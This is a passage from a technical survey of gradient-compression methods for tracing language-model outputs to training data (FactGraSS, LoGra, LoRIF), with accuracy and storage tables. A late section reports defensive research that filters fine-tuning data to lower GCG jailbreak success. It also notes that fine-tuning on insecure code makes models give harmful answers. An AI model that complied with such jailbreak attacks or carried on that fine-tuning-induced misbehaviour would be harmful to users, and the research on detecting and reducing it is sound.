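(2/D) × (1 − Σgᵢ⁴/(Σgᵢ²)²)

which never exceeds the 2/D of a dense Gaussian matrix. The typical error is therefore no worse, but the rare large errors can be.

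The fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform, which TRAK's code uses, reduces this risk. *The Fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform is Even Faster* (2022) explains that the transform flips signs at random and applies a Hadamard transform, which spreads large entries over the whole vector before a sparse matrix shortens it. The spreading step takes extra time and can't skip zeros.

Hu and colleagues were motivated partly by the chance to skip zeros. In a network with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, many entries of a per-example gradient are exactly zero. Skipping them probably helps less with language models. GPT-2 and Llama use smoother activation functions that rarely give exact zeros, and a gradient entry summed over tokens is zero only if every token's contribution is zero or the contributions cancel.

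### Why fewer operations can take longer

Replacing LoGra's two Gaussian matrices with sparse ones reduces the arithmetic but can make compression slower. In GPT-2 small, projecting 768 activations to 32 dimensions takes 24,576 multiplications with a dense matrix and 768 additions with an SJLT. When Hu and colleagues used SJLTs on both sides, compressing the gradients took about 133 seconds instead of 21.

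An SJLT can be slow on a GPU because the GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and several may try to add to the same output position. They then have to take turns, and with only 32 positions this happens constantly. The random positions also scatter the memory accesses. *FlashSketch* (Dwaraknath, Kim and Pilanci, 2026) explains that the speed of sparse projections is limited by moving data rather than by arithmetic, and that random destinations make it hard to reuse the GPU's small, fast memory. Dense matrix multiplication reads memory in a regular order, and GPU makers have optimized it heavily.

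Hu and colleagues wrote their own GPU code, which divides the input among the threads to reduce these conflicts. It was still slower than dense multiplication at the sizes LoGra uses. FlashSketch changes the random matrix as well as the code. It divides the input and output into blocks and computes each output block from only a few input blocks. One group of threads can then add up an output block in fast memory and write it out once. In an attribution test on a small classifier of handwritten digits, this was up to 3.2 times as fast as Hu and colleagues' code, with the same LDS. Its speedup is also smaller when the output is short, because there are too few blocks to keep the GPU busy.

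More dimensions per side would suit the SJLT better, but would make the curvature matrix too large. With k dimensions per side, the matrix has k⁴ entries per layer, so going from 64 to 256 raises the count from 16.8 million to 4.3 billion. A system could instead build the full gradient and project it directly to 4,096 values, but LoGra is designed to avoid building that gradient.

### Random and learned masks

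A random mask chooses some weights at random and keeps only the entries for those same weights from every gradient. This requires no arithmetic if the gradients have already been computed. The dot product of two masked gradients equals the dot product of the model's gradients when all other weights are frozen.

A learned mask chooses the weights using data. Each weight j gets an adjustable number Sⱼ, and the sigmoid function σ turns it into a multiplier between 0 and 1. The optimizer looks for the S that maximizes

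average over queries of corr(g₁·q, …, g_N·q; ĝ₁·q̂, …, ĝ_N·q̂) − μ Σⱼ σ(Sⱼ)

where ĝ and q̂ are the gradients after multiplication by σ(S). The correlation compares a query's scores for all N training examples before and after masking. The penalty, with strength μ, pushes the multipliers towards zero. Afterwards, the system keeps the weights whose multipliers are at least 0.5, or simply the highest ones if it needs an exact number.

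The objective uses plain dot products, without the inverse curvature, so the best mask for it may not be the best for influence scores. For a linear layer, the system can learn one number per input and one per output. In a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, that is 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The original GraSS method first masks the flattened gradient, then applies an SJLT to the remaining entries. Hu and colleagues tested it on ResNet9, an image classifier with 4.8 million weights. The mask kept 32,768 entries of each gradient, and the SJLT reduced these to 8,192 values.

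| Compression of ResNet9 gradients | LDS | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Random mask | 0.424 | 0.13 s |
| GraSS with a random mask | 0.455 | 0.40 s |
| SJLT | 0.475 | 17.5 s |
| Fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform | 0.475 | 81.9 s |

GraSS recovers more than half of the accuracy that the mask loses, in a small fraction of the SJLT's time, but it requires computing the full gradient first.

### The three steps of FactGraSS

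FactGraSS adapts this to linear layers, where a system can work from the token factors:

1. It keeps k′ of the input activations and k′ of the output gradients, using the same two masks for every token and every text.
2. It multiplies the shortened vectors for each token and adds up the products, which gives a k′ by k′ gradient.
3. It flattens this small gradient and applies one SJLT to it, leaving D values.

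Unlike LoGra, which factors its whole projection, this method factors only the masking, using a separate mask for each side. It applies the SJLT to the combined gradient, so the SJLT's input and output are long enough for it to run efficiently.

The earlier layer has three inputs and two outputs, and its summed gradient matrix has rows (1, 2, 4) and (−1, 1, −1). If the masks keep the first and third inputs and both outputs, the activations become (1, 2) and (0, 1), while the output gradients stay (1, −1) and (2, 1). The outer products of each output gradient with its activation add up to a matrix with rows (1, 4) and (−1, −1), which is the full gradient without its middle column. Flattening this matrix column by column gives (1, −1, 4, −1), which the SJLT above mapped to (2, 5).

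Anyone using plain dot products has to correct for the size of the mask. On average, the masked dot product is k′²/(n_in n_out) times the true one, so without a correction, wide layers contribute too little. An undamped inverse curvature matrix cancels this factor, but damping makes the cancellation inexact.

The D values that the SJLT outputs no longer form a matrix with meaningful rows and columns. FactGraSS therefore saves computation but not storage, and its output is poorly suited to LoRIF's method of storing gradients as pairs of vectors.

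### When FactGraSS needs less work than LoGra

Let the target be k dimensions a side, so that D = k², and let the masks keep k′ = ck coordinates on each side. For a square layer with n weights, Hu and colleagues count LoGra's work as k√n and that of FactGraSS as k′². FactGraSS then needs less work if

c²k² ≤ k√n

Dividing by k² gives c² ≤ √n/k, which is the same as √(n/D), so

c ≤ (n/D)^(1/4)

Because n/D is the square of the reduction factor f, the limit on c is also √f. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer projected to 64 dimensions per side, n/D is 4,096 and f is 64, so c can be up to 8. Hu and colleagues used c = 2 for their language models.

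The table gives the exact counts. Its last row is the standard deviation of the squared norm for a one-token gradient, assuming the activations and output gradients are normally distributed.

| | LoGra | FactGraSS, c = 2 | FactGraSS, c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions or coordinates a side | 64 | 128 | 512 |
| Multiplications per token | 528,384 | 16,384 | 262,144 |
| Additions per text for the SJLT | none | 16,384 | 262,144 |
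| Values kept | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Error for one token | 25% | 18% | 9% |

The formula counts only one of LoGra's two sides, so it underestimates the break-even point. At c = 8, FactGraSS still takes only half as many multiplications as LoGra, and the two break even at about c = 11 for this layer. A larger c also makes the projection more accurate without storing more values, so c = 2 is a cautious choice for speed that gives up some accuracy.

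Most of the remaining error comes from the two masks. For the one-token gradient, a mask that picks 4,096 entries from anywhere in the matrix, as Liu and colleagues' library allows, has an error of only 4.4%. It takes 4,096 multiplications per token, a quarter of what FactGraSS takes at c = 2, but the factored mask accesses memory more regularly.

### Accuracy and speed on GPT-2

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 4,656 texts from WikiText and measured LDS with 50 retrained models. All methods used the same kind of influence score, with a separate curvature matrix for each layer. The number of values is given per layer.

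| LDS | 256 values | 1,024 values | 4,096 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random masks only | 0.103 | 0.148 | 0.239 |
| Learned masks only | 0.100 | 0.162 | 0.227 |
| SJLT on each side | 0.124 | 0.190 | 0.239 |
| FactGraSS, random masks | 0.113 | 0.178 | 0.236 |
| FactGraSS, learned masks | 0.110 | 0.186 | 0.238 |
| LoGra | 0.119 | 0.182 | 0.234 |

| Compression time in seconds | 256 values | 1,024 values | 4,096 values |
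|---|---|---|---|
| Random masks only | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Learned masks only | 5.9 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| SJLT on each side | 132.5 | 133.4 | 136.5 |
| FactGraSS, random masks | 6.6 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| FactGraSS, learned masks | 7.3 | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| LoGra | 20.5 | 21.0 | 22.2 |

At 4,096 values, FactGraSS with random masks matched LoGra's accuracy and was 3.5 times as fast. With only 50 retrained models, a difference of a few thousandths in LDS is too small to rank the methods. At 256 values, LoGra was slightly ahead.

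The multiplication counts also predict the times poorly. LoGra took only 8% longer at 4,096 values than at 256, although its matrices have four times as many rows. Masks alone need very little arithmetic but still took more than five seconds. FactGraSS took little longer than that, so a projection with less arithmetic could hardly be faster.

Learned masks gave no consistent benefit on GPT-2, and they require a separate optimization before indexing starts. Fitting the projection to the data may work better when the method can choose any directions instead of individual weights. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) chooses directions with principal component analysis and keeps one bit per coordinate. On GPT-2, this method predicted retraining outcomes better than GraSS, LoGra and LoRIF, with one-sixteenth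 of the storage. Part of the gain may come from the one-bit storage and from using EK-FAC for the curvature.

### A smaller gain for the whole indexing job

In a larger test, Hu and colleagues indexed a billion tokens of web text with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one GPU. At 4,096 values per layer, LoGra compressed 26,863 tokens per second and FactGraSS compressed 73,811, about 2.7 times as many. But the whole cache stage also includes running the model and saving the results, and its speed rose only from 7,367 tokens per second with LoGra to 8,681 with FactGraSS. Across the three compressed sizes they tested, FactGraSS made this stage about 17% faster on average.

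Converting the speeds into time per token explains the difference:

| Microseconds per token | Compression | Whole cache stage |
|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 37.2 | 135.7 |
| FactGraSS | 13.5 | 115.2 |
| Time saved | 23.7 | 20.5 |

Compression takes up only 27% of LoGra's cache stage, so eliminating it entirely would make the stage only 38% faster. FactGraSS cuts compression time by 23.7 microseconds out of the stage's total of 135.7, which by itself would make the stage 21% faster. The measured gain at this size was 18%, because the rest of the stage took about three microseconds longer with FactGraSS. For the billion tokens, FactGraSS reduces the time from 37.7 hours to 32.0.

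There is much less evidence about accuracy at this scale. Hu and colleagues show one example, in which the passage retrieved for the prompt "To improve data privacy" was about jailed journalists and also mentioned the privacy policies of news websites. They picked the passage from the ten highest-ranked texts after filtering out outliers such as error messages. The masks also keep a much smaller share of the weights in a model of this size. Keeping 128 coordinates on each side retains 2.8% of the weights in a 768 by 768 layer of GPT-2, but only 0.1% in a 4,096 by 4,096 layer of Llama.

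### Why random masks work at all

Surprisingly, random masks alone did as well as LoGra on GPT-2 at 4,096 values. Hu and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. They took the idea of masking from research on pruning, which finds that networks have many redundant weights, and from distributed training, where systems can drop most gradient entries with little harm. But those methods usually keep the largest values, rather than choosing at random.

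Sampling may partly explain why masks work, since a random subset of coordinates estimates a gradient dot product well unless a few coordinates carry most of the gradient. Dwaraknath and colleagues tried a similar, very fast projection that ignores some input coordinates entirely. It has no worst-case guarantee, because a vector concentrated on the ignored coordinates is lost, and it worked well on only a few of their datasets.

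The small training set may also have helped. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* shows that, without damping, computing influence exactly requires at least as many projected values as the rank of the curvature matrix, whether the projection is a mask or a Gaussian matrix. With 4,656 training texts, each layer's curvature matrix has a rank of at most 4,656, so 4,096 values are nearly enough and the choice of projection may matter little. At 1,024 values, which is well short of that bound, random masks scored 0.148 and LoGra 0.182. For an index of millions of texts, 4,096 values would also fall well short of the rank, so the tie at 4,096 values may not carry over.

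This can't be the whole explanation, because the ResNet9 mask kept 8,192 entries for 5,000 training images and still scored well below the SJLT. Hu and colleagues also used damping, which the condition doesn't cover.

Before choosing masks, a builder can check for concentrated coordinates by computing κ = n_in Σaᵢ⁴/(Σaᵢ²)² for a sample of activation vectors. κ is about 3 if the entries are normally distributed. The relative variance of the masked squared norm on that side is roughly (κ − 1)/k′, so with k′ = 128, the relative standard deviation is 12.5% for κ = 3 and 88% for κ = 100. The same check works for output gradients. A high κ doesn't always mean that masking will produce poor rankings. If the same few activations are large in every text, they may do little to distinguish texts, and dropping them could even improve the rankings.

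## Storing each projected gradient as a few vectors

FactGraSS computes projected gradients faster than LoGra but stores as many values. At 64 dimensions a side, an index for Llama 3 8B takes 1.8 MB per text, or 1.8 TB for a million texts. LoRIF (low-rank influence functions), Li and colleagues' method, replaces each projected matrix with a few pairs of vectors. With one pair per matrix, the million-text index takes 57 GB.

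### From a matrix to a pair of vectors

A projected gradient G̃ has k_out rows and k_in columns. LoRIF approximates it with c outer products,

G̃ ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + … + u_c v_cᵀ

and stores only the vectors. This takes c(k_in + k_out) numbers instead of k_in × k_out. For a 64 by 64 matrix, that is 128 numbers instead of 4,096 at c = 1, and 512 at c = 4. At c = 32 the vectors take as much space as the matrix.

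The approximation with the smallest squared error uses the directions with the c largest singular values. Power iteration finds them without computing the others. For c = 1, the program starts with a random vector v, computes u = G̃v, then v = G̃ᵀu, and repeats. Each round multiplies v's component along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the component with the largest singular value soon dominates. For larger c, the program iterates c vectors together and keeps them perpendicular. Li and colleagues used 8 rounds for c = 1 and 16 for larger c, and found that more rounds didn't improve attribution.

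For example, treat the gradient matrix from the earlier sections, with rows (1, 2, 4) and (−1, 1, −1), as a projected gradient. Starting from v = (1, 1, 1), the first round gives u = (7, −1) and v = (8, 13, 29), and the next gives u = (150, −24). The ratio of u's second entry to its first is then −0.160, compared with the exact value of −0.162. Scaled to length 1, u is about (0.99, −0.16), and the matching v is (1.15, 1.81, 4.11). Their outer product has rows (1.13, 1.79, 4.06) and (−0.18, −0.29, −0.66), which is close to the original in the first row but not in the second.

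To compare two texts, a system can use the vectors directly. At c = 1,

⟨uvᵀ, u′v′ᵀ⟩ = (u·u′)(v·v′)

When c is 1, the dot product of two stored gradients follows the same identity as for one-token gradients, because a rank-one matrix has the same form as the gradient of a single token. With 64 dimensions on each side, this takes 129 multiplications, compared with 4,096 for the full matrices. For larger c, the system adds up the products for all c² combinations of pairs. With many queries, rebuilding the matrices takes less computation once c reaches 6.

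### Why the projection comes first

Low-rank storage can't replace the projection. One pair of vectors for an unprojected 4,096 by 4,096 layer has 8,192 numbers, twice as many as the whole projected matrix. Without projection, the curvature matrix would also have 16.8 million rows and columns, and Li and colleagues give this size as the main reason for projecting first.

Projecting first also reduces the computation needed for the power iteration. Eight rounds on a 64 by 64 matrix take 65,536 multiplications per text, while projecting a 512-token text takes 268 million. Eight rounds on the unprojected matrix would take another 268 million, and the system would have to either build that matrix or work through its token factors in every round.

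### What a rank-one approximation discards

The energy of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. Li and colleagues measured how much energy the approximation keeps, using 1,000 projected gradients from each of three models:

| Energy kept | c = 1, attention | c = 1, feed-forward | c = 4, attention | c = 4, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
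| GPT-2 small | 37.6% | 30.2% | 67.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 38.8% | 31.2% | 63.5% | 51.3% |
| Apertus-70B | 74.3% | 55.0% | 93.8% | 77.1% |

For comparison, a 64 by 64 matrix of independent random numbers would keep only about 6% at c = 1. Gradients keep more because the outer products of a text's tokens are strongly correlated, so they add up mostly along a few directions. Li and colleagues don't attribute Apertus-70B's higher figures to its size, since its architecture, training data and projected dimensions also differ from those of the other models.

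On GPT-2 small and OLMo-3-7B, then, storing only one pair of vectors loses more than 60% of the energy. Even a small loss can change a score. The example matrix keeps 90% of its energy at rank one, but its dot product with the earlier query changes from −1 to about +1.2 because the discarded part contained the negative contributions that had offset the positive ones.

This error is also systematic, unlike the error of random projection, which averages to zero over random draws. Power iteration always removes the weaker directions, so a text's dot product with itself can only shrink. It shrinks least for texts whose gradients have one dominant direction, which may rank short or repetitive texts higher.

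### Why a larger projection can make up for it

Halving the reduction factor f doubles the number of dimensions on each side. The full projected matrix then takes four times the space, but a pair of vectors takes only twice as much. Storing pairs therefore allows a much larger projection in the same space.

In a GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, f = 16 gives a 48 by 192 matrix with 9,216 entries. At f = 4 the matrix is 192 by 768 and has 147,456 entries, but its rank-one version is a pair of vectors with 960 numbers in total, which takes about a tenth of the space of the full f = 16 matrix.

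Li and colleagues tested this trade-off on GPT-2 small with 232,585 training texts from WikiText-103. They measured LDS with 100 random halves of the data, training five models on each half to reduce noise.

| Method | f | c | Storage | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 32 | – | 35.9 GiB | 0.137 |
| LoRIF | 16 | 1 | 4.1 GiB | 0.139 |
| LoGra | 16 | – | 143.7 GiB | 0.214 |
| LoRIF | 4 | 1 | 16.6 GiB | 0.207 |
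| LoGra | 8 | – | 574.9 GiB | 0.312 |
| LoRIF | 4 | 32 | 511.0 GiB | 0.343 |

The confidence intervals are about ±0.01, so the first two pairs are ties in accuracy, and LoRIF uses nearly nine times less storage in both. In the last pair, LoRIF is more accurate but uses only 11% less storage.

A crude copy of a large matrix can match an exact copy of a smaller one, partly because a larger projection adds less random error to the directions that survive. Different texts also have different vectors, so although each stored matrix has rank one, together the matrices can span all D dimensions. The index can therefore separate texts along many more directions than a small projection allows. Raising c only makes each gradient's copy more accurate within the space that the projection has already fixed.

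### The curvature matrix as the next limit

A larger D creates a problem elsewhere. LoGra's curvature matrix has D rows and D columns for each layer, and its size doesn't depend on how the system stores the gradients. LoRIF replaces it with r directions of D entries each. The table gives the sizes at four bytes per number:

| | 64 a side | 256 a side |
|---|---|---|
| D | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Entries in one layer's curvature matrix | 16.8 million | 4.3 billion |
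| Memory for one layer | 67 MB | 17 GB |
| Memory for 224 layers | 15 GB | 3.8 TB |
| LoRIF's version with r = 256, one layer | 4 MB | 67 MB |

The time to invert the matrix grows as D³, so it increases 4,096-fold between these two columns. Li and colleagues put the practical limit at about 100,000 dimensions per layer. The GPT-2 layer above has 147,456 dimensions at f = 4, and its curvature matrix alone would take up 87 GB.

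To find the r directions, LoRIF treats the projected gradients of the N training texts as the rows of a matrix G. A truncated singular value decomposition (SVD) approximates G by its r largest singular values σᵢ and their directions vᵢ. Each vᵢ has D entries and belongs to the whole dataset, unlike the short vectors stored for each text. The curvature GᵀG then becomes a sum of r terms, σᵢ²vᵢvᵢᵀ. A randomized algorithm computes the decomposition while rebuilding the gradients from their stored vectors one batch at a time, so G never has to fit in memory.

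The Woodbury identity gives the inverse of a simple matrix plus a low-rank one without inverting anything of size D by D. Here it turns the damped influence into

influence ≈ (1/λ) [ q·g − Σᵢ σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + λ) × (vᵢ·q)(vᵢ·g) ]

where the sum runs over the r retained directions. The score starts as the plain dot product and then loses most of the contribution from each direction of high curvature. With r = 0 it is the dot product divided by λ.

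In the earlier example with two weights, both gradients were (1, 1), the curvatures were 10 and 0.0001, and λ was 0.1. Truncating to the first direction gives 10 × (2 − 10/10.1), or 10.10, compared with 10.09 for the full calculation. In general, a discarded direction with curvature μ counts 1 + μ/λ times as much as it should. The error is small if μ is far below λ, but the direction's contribution doubles if they are equal.

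Truncation therefore differs from projection onto principal components, which removes directions of low curvature altogether. In tests with little damping on two small image datasets, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* found that removing these directions clearly lowered LDS.

The singular values of G fall off only moderately. In GPT-2 small, the top 10% of directions hold 49% of the energy in an attention layer and 42% in a feed-forward layer. The corresponding figures are 43% and 36% for OLMo-3-7B, and 77% and 53% for Apertus-70B. Li and colleagues nevertheless found that LDS levels off when r is still far below D. They explain that a direction with a small singular value affects the correction very little because its multiplier, σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + λ), is small and the average training gradient has a squared component of only σᵢ²/N along it.

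Stronger damping also makes the discarded directions matter less. LoGra sets λ to a tenth of the curvature's average eigenvalue, while LoRIF's experiments use a tenth of the average over only the top r eigenvalues, which is larger. Changing r therefore changes λ. The public code now uses half the average over all D dimensions, which Li and colleagues found more stable across values of r, and adds an option to replace the discarded curvature with a constant.

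A low-rank inverse can also be numerically accurate and still barely change the ranking. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, built a curvature matrix from a small group of examples and found that swapping in a different group gave almost identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.993. The gradients were nearly perpendicular to one another, so the few directions in the matrix barely overlapped with the query gradient, and the inverse did little more than rescale it. LoRIF fits its directions to the whole training set, which makes this problem less likely, but a small r could still cause it. A builder can check by comparing the corrected ranking with that of the plain dot product.

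### Choosing f, c and r

Li and colleagues also switched off each approximation in turn. At f = 4 on GPT-2 small, the results were:

| Storage of each gradient | r | Storage | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 16,384 | 2,298 GiB | 0.388 |
| c = 32 | 16,384 | 511 GiB | 0.343 |
| c = 16 | 16,384 | 256 GiB | 0.306 |
| Full matrix | 4,096 | 2,298 GiB | 0.353 |
| c = 1 | 4,096 | 16.6 GiB | 0.207 |

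With r fixed at 4,096, storing one pair of vectors instead of the full matrix cuts storage by 99% but lowers the LDS by about 41%. LoRIF's advantage over LoGra therefore comes from the larger projection that low-rank storage makes practical.

The truncated SVD reduces accuracy much less. At f = 16 and c = 1, LDS was 0.141 with the full curvature matrix and 0.139 with r = 2,048. At f = 4 the full curvature matrix didn't fit in the GPU's 141 GiB of memory, so truncation was the only option.

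From these tests Li and colleagues derive a rule for spending a fixed budget:

1. Choose the smallest f, and so the largest D, that is feasible.
2. Keep c as low as possible, and raise it only if the quality is too low and f can't go any lower.
3. Make r as large as memory allows, until the quality stops improving.

Lowering f brings smaller gains as f decreases. At c = 1, reducing f from 16 to 8 raised LDS from 0.14 to 0.19, and reducing it from 8 to 4 raised LDS only to 0.21, while storage doubled each time. Then raising c to 16 and increasing r brought LDS to 0.31 but took 15 times the space. The rule summarizes experiments mostly on one small model, and the best setting may differ for other data or another measure of quality.

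### Results on models with 7 and 70 billion parameters

For larger models, Li and colleagues indexed fine-tuning data instead of pretraining data, with 2.2 million examples for OLMo-3-7B and 3.8 million for Apertus-70B. The queries were 1,000 prompts with the model's own responses. Retraining would have taken too much compute, so they used the tail-patch score, but took a single training step on all the top-ranked examples together (8 for OLMo and 48 for Apertus). Chang and colleagues took a separate step for each example, so the two papers' percentages aren't comparable.

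| Model | Method | f | Storage | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Projected dot product | 128 | 1,639 GiB | 0.411% |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGra | 128 | 1,639 GiB | 0.546% |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF | 128 | 81 GiB | 0.495% |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF | 16 | 647 GiB | 0.986% |
| Apertus-70B | LoGra | 512 | 1,815 GiB | 0.177% |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF | 256 | 334 GiB | 0.262% |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF | 64 | 1,335 GiB | 0.391% |

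All LoRIF runs used c = 1, with r = 256 for OLMo and 512 for Apertus. On OLMo at f = 128, low-rank storage and truncation together reduced the score by 9% and the storage by a factor of 20. Using part of the saved space for a larger projection gave a score 1.8 times LoGra's with 40% as much storage.

For an OLMo attention layer, f = 16 means 256 dimensions on each side, the larger size in the curvature table. For each such layer, LoGra would need 17 GB for the curvature and would also have to store 65,536 values per text.

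The Apertus results don't include runs of both methods at the same f, so they don't show how much the approximations degrade attribution on that model. At f = 512, LoGra's index for this model fills 1.9 TB, even though the projection reduces a vector of 8,192 activations to 16 numbers.

### Other methods at equal storage

FactGraSS stores a full vector of D values for each layer, so a fixed budget forces it to use a small D. Li and colleagues compared it with LoRIF on GPT-2 small, giving both the same amount of disk space:

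| LDS | 4.1 GiB | 16.6 GiB |
|---|---|---|
| FactGraSS, random masks | 0.053 | 0.097 |
| FactGraSS, learned masks | 0.056 | 0.095 |
| LoRIF | 0.139 | 0.207 |

At 16.6 GiB, FactGraSS required f = 48, which leaves 1,024 values for the 768 by 3,072 layer. The comparison is about storage, so it isn't evidence against the masks, which are meant to save computation.

FactGraSS and LoRIF can be combined if the system leaves out FactGraSS's final sparse projection, which would destroy the rows and columns that LoRIF needs. Li and colleagues masked the activations and output gradients before multiplying them and finding the pair of vectors. At 16.6 GiB, compression ran 1.39 times as fast, and LDS stayed at 0.207 with learned masks but fell to 0.199 with random ones. At 4.1 GiB, compression ran 1.35 times as fast, but LDS fell from 0.139 to 0.126 with random masks and 0.114 with learned ones. These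 timings exclude the model's forward and backward passes, disk access and the fitting of the learned masks, so the speedup for a whole indexing job would be smaller.

Storing each number at lower precision also saves space. One pair of vectors for a 64 by 64 matrix takes 256 bytes in half precision. The method of Heo and colleagues uses 258 bytes to store the signs of 2,048 coordinates and one shared scale. The coordinates are principal components of the curvature-corrected gradients, and the query stays at full precision. On OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the method's rankings agreed with EK-FAC's better than those of LoRIF, LoGra or GraSS did at equal storage.

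EK-FAC also supplies this method's curvature correction, which gives the method an advantage in such a test. When Heo and colleagues gave LoGra and GraSS the same correction, their method still did better. Their method also needs large matrices that all the texts share. At 2,048 coordinates per layer, these take about 1 GB per layer for the 32-billion-parameter model, or roughly 480 GB in total. The gradients take 115.6 KB per text, so the shared matrices take more space than the gradients until the index holds about four million texts.

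### Low rank for queries and for whole training runs

Grosse and colleagues had already used low-rank approximations in 2023 to fit many query gradients in memory at once. They applied the inverse curvature to each query gradient, then stored the result at rank 32. On a model with 52 billion parameters, this caused negligible error in the influence scores. For an unprojected 4,096 by 4,096 layer, rank 32 takes 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. That is small enough to store for a few hundred queries but far too large for millions of training texts, so LoRIF projects the gradients first and uses a much lower rank. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used Grosse and colleagues' method of storing query gradients to search 5 million documents in one pass.

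*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) instead stores exact pairs of activations and output gradients during training to estimate the effect of removing an example from one particular training step. The method works backwards from the last step and reduces an example's influence if the model later trained on similar ones. It needs the gradients from when the model trained on each example, which can't be recovered by running the finished model over the data.

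For large models, the method projects both sides of each pair. If each example has one input vector, as in a simple image classifier, the pair stores the projected gradient compactly and exactly. A text has one pair per token, so 512 tokens with 64 dimensions per side take 65,536 numbers. LoRIF's single pair takes 128 numbers but only approximates the projected gradient.

### Tracing a loss of safety in fine-tuning data

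*Follow the Gradient*, published in October 2026, simplifies the method further in order to filter a whole fine-tuning dataset. This version, SimpleLoRIF, projects each layer's gradient to a 32 × 32 matrix and keeps only one pair of vectors for it, which takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. It leaves out the curvature correction and runs the backward pass through only the last four transformer blocks.

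The researchers used a 0.6-billion-parameter model to process all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset, in 61 minutes on eight GPUs. An index covering the seven linear layers in each of the four blocks takes about 3.4 GB in half precision.

They compared these examples with 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset, grouped into clusters. An average of rank-one matrices usually has a higher rank. But the dot product with an average equals the average of the dot products, so the stored vectors are enough to score a text against a cluster exactly. For large clusters, it is less work to build the average matrix M once and then compute uᵀMv, which takes about 1,056 multiplications per layer regardless of cluster size.

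The researchers removed the 20% of examples that scored highest and fine-tuned several models on the rest. They then attacked the models with GCG, which adds an optimized string of characters to a harmful request to make the model comply.

| GCG attack success | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a language-model judge | 20% removed by SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
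| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The filter helped all four models, although a different, smaller model computed the gradients. Scores on tests of general ability mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data.

The researchers leave out the curvature, arguing that they use the scores only to rank examples. That argument is weak, because the curvature correction also changes the ranking. On GPT-2 small at f = 8, Li and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.058 for the projected dot product and 0.312 for LoGra. A better justification is that the filter worked. Removing a fifth of a dataset also requires less precision than finding the few texts behind one answer, since a filter can misplace many examples and still remove mostly harmful ones.

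The same vectors were less reliable at detecting a subtler connection. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers tested whether the gradients of these harmful answers were more similar to the gradients of the insecure code than to those of similar but secure code. They compared random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, where chance is 50%. The insecure example scored higher in 86.5% of pairs for a fine-tuned Mistral model, but in only 60.4% for a fine-tuned Qwen model. When the Qwen model processed Mistral's harmful answers instead of its own, the figure fell to 24.7%, so the secure example usually scored higher.

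## Budgeting disk, memory and time

Four choices determine how much disk space an index needs: which layers to capture, how many dimensions to keep on each side, how many bytes to use per number, and how many examples to include. The total is

bytes = examples × bytes per number × values per example

where each layer adds k_in × k_out values if the system stores full matrices, or k_in + k_out if it stores one pair of vectors.

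### An index for OLMo-3-7B

OLMo-3-7B is a convenient model for a worked budget because Li and colleagues timed both the indexing and the queries. Each of its 32 blocks contains four attention layers of 4,096 by 4,096 and three feed-forward layers that connect 4,096 dimensions to 11,008. We capture all 224 of these layers, but not the embeddings or the output layer.

With a reduction factor of f = 128, the sides shrink to 32 and 86. Each block then stores 4 × 32 × 32 + 3 × 32 × 86 = 12,352 values as full matrices, or 4 × 64 + 3 × 118 = 610 values as pairs of vectors. In half precision, that comes to 791 KB or 39 KB per example for the whole model.

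The table extends this to 2.2 million fine-tuning examples and a larger projection with f = 16. The sizes are calculated from the formula, using four bytes per number for curvature data and r = 256 directions for the low-rank versions. Li and colleagues measured the times on one H200 GPU, with examples cut to 1,024 tokens.

| | Full, f = 128 | One pair, f = 128 | Full, f = 16 | One pair, f = 16 |
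|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size per example | 791 KB | 39 KB | 50.6 MB | 312 KB |
| Disk for gradients | 1.74 TB | 86 GB | 111 TB | 687 GB |
| Curvature data | 3.4 GB | 0.4 GB | 14 TB | 26 GB |
| Gradient pass | 67.5 hours | 67.5 hours | – | 70 hours |
| Curvature computation | 13.5 minutes | 2 minutes | – | 2 hours |
| Scoring 1,000 queries | 782 s | 36 s | – | 470 s |

The calculated disk sizes are within about 1% of those Li and colleagues report, and the difference comes from rounding the number of examples. They didn't run the third configuration, whose 111 TB index would be far larger than their server's 7 TB drive. Their full-matrix index at f = 128 loaded at about 2.25 GB per second. At that speed, reading the 111 TB index would take nearly 14 hours for each batch of queries.

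Precision is the easiest of the four choices to change, since storing each number in four bytes instead of two doubles the gradient storage. Quirke and colleagues caution that nobody has properly measured how collecting gradients at lower precision affects accuracy.

The index doesn't have to fit in GPU memory, because the system reads it in batches. The gradient pass needs more memory, since it has to hold the model and its activations. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, Choe and colleagues measured 23 GB when processing one text at a time and 79 GB with batches of 16, which were 37% faster.

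### Where LoGra's 6,500-fold speedup comes from

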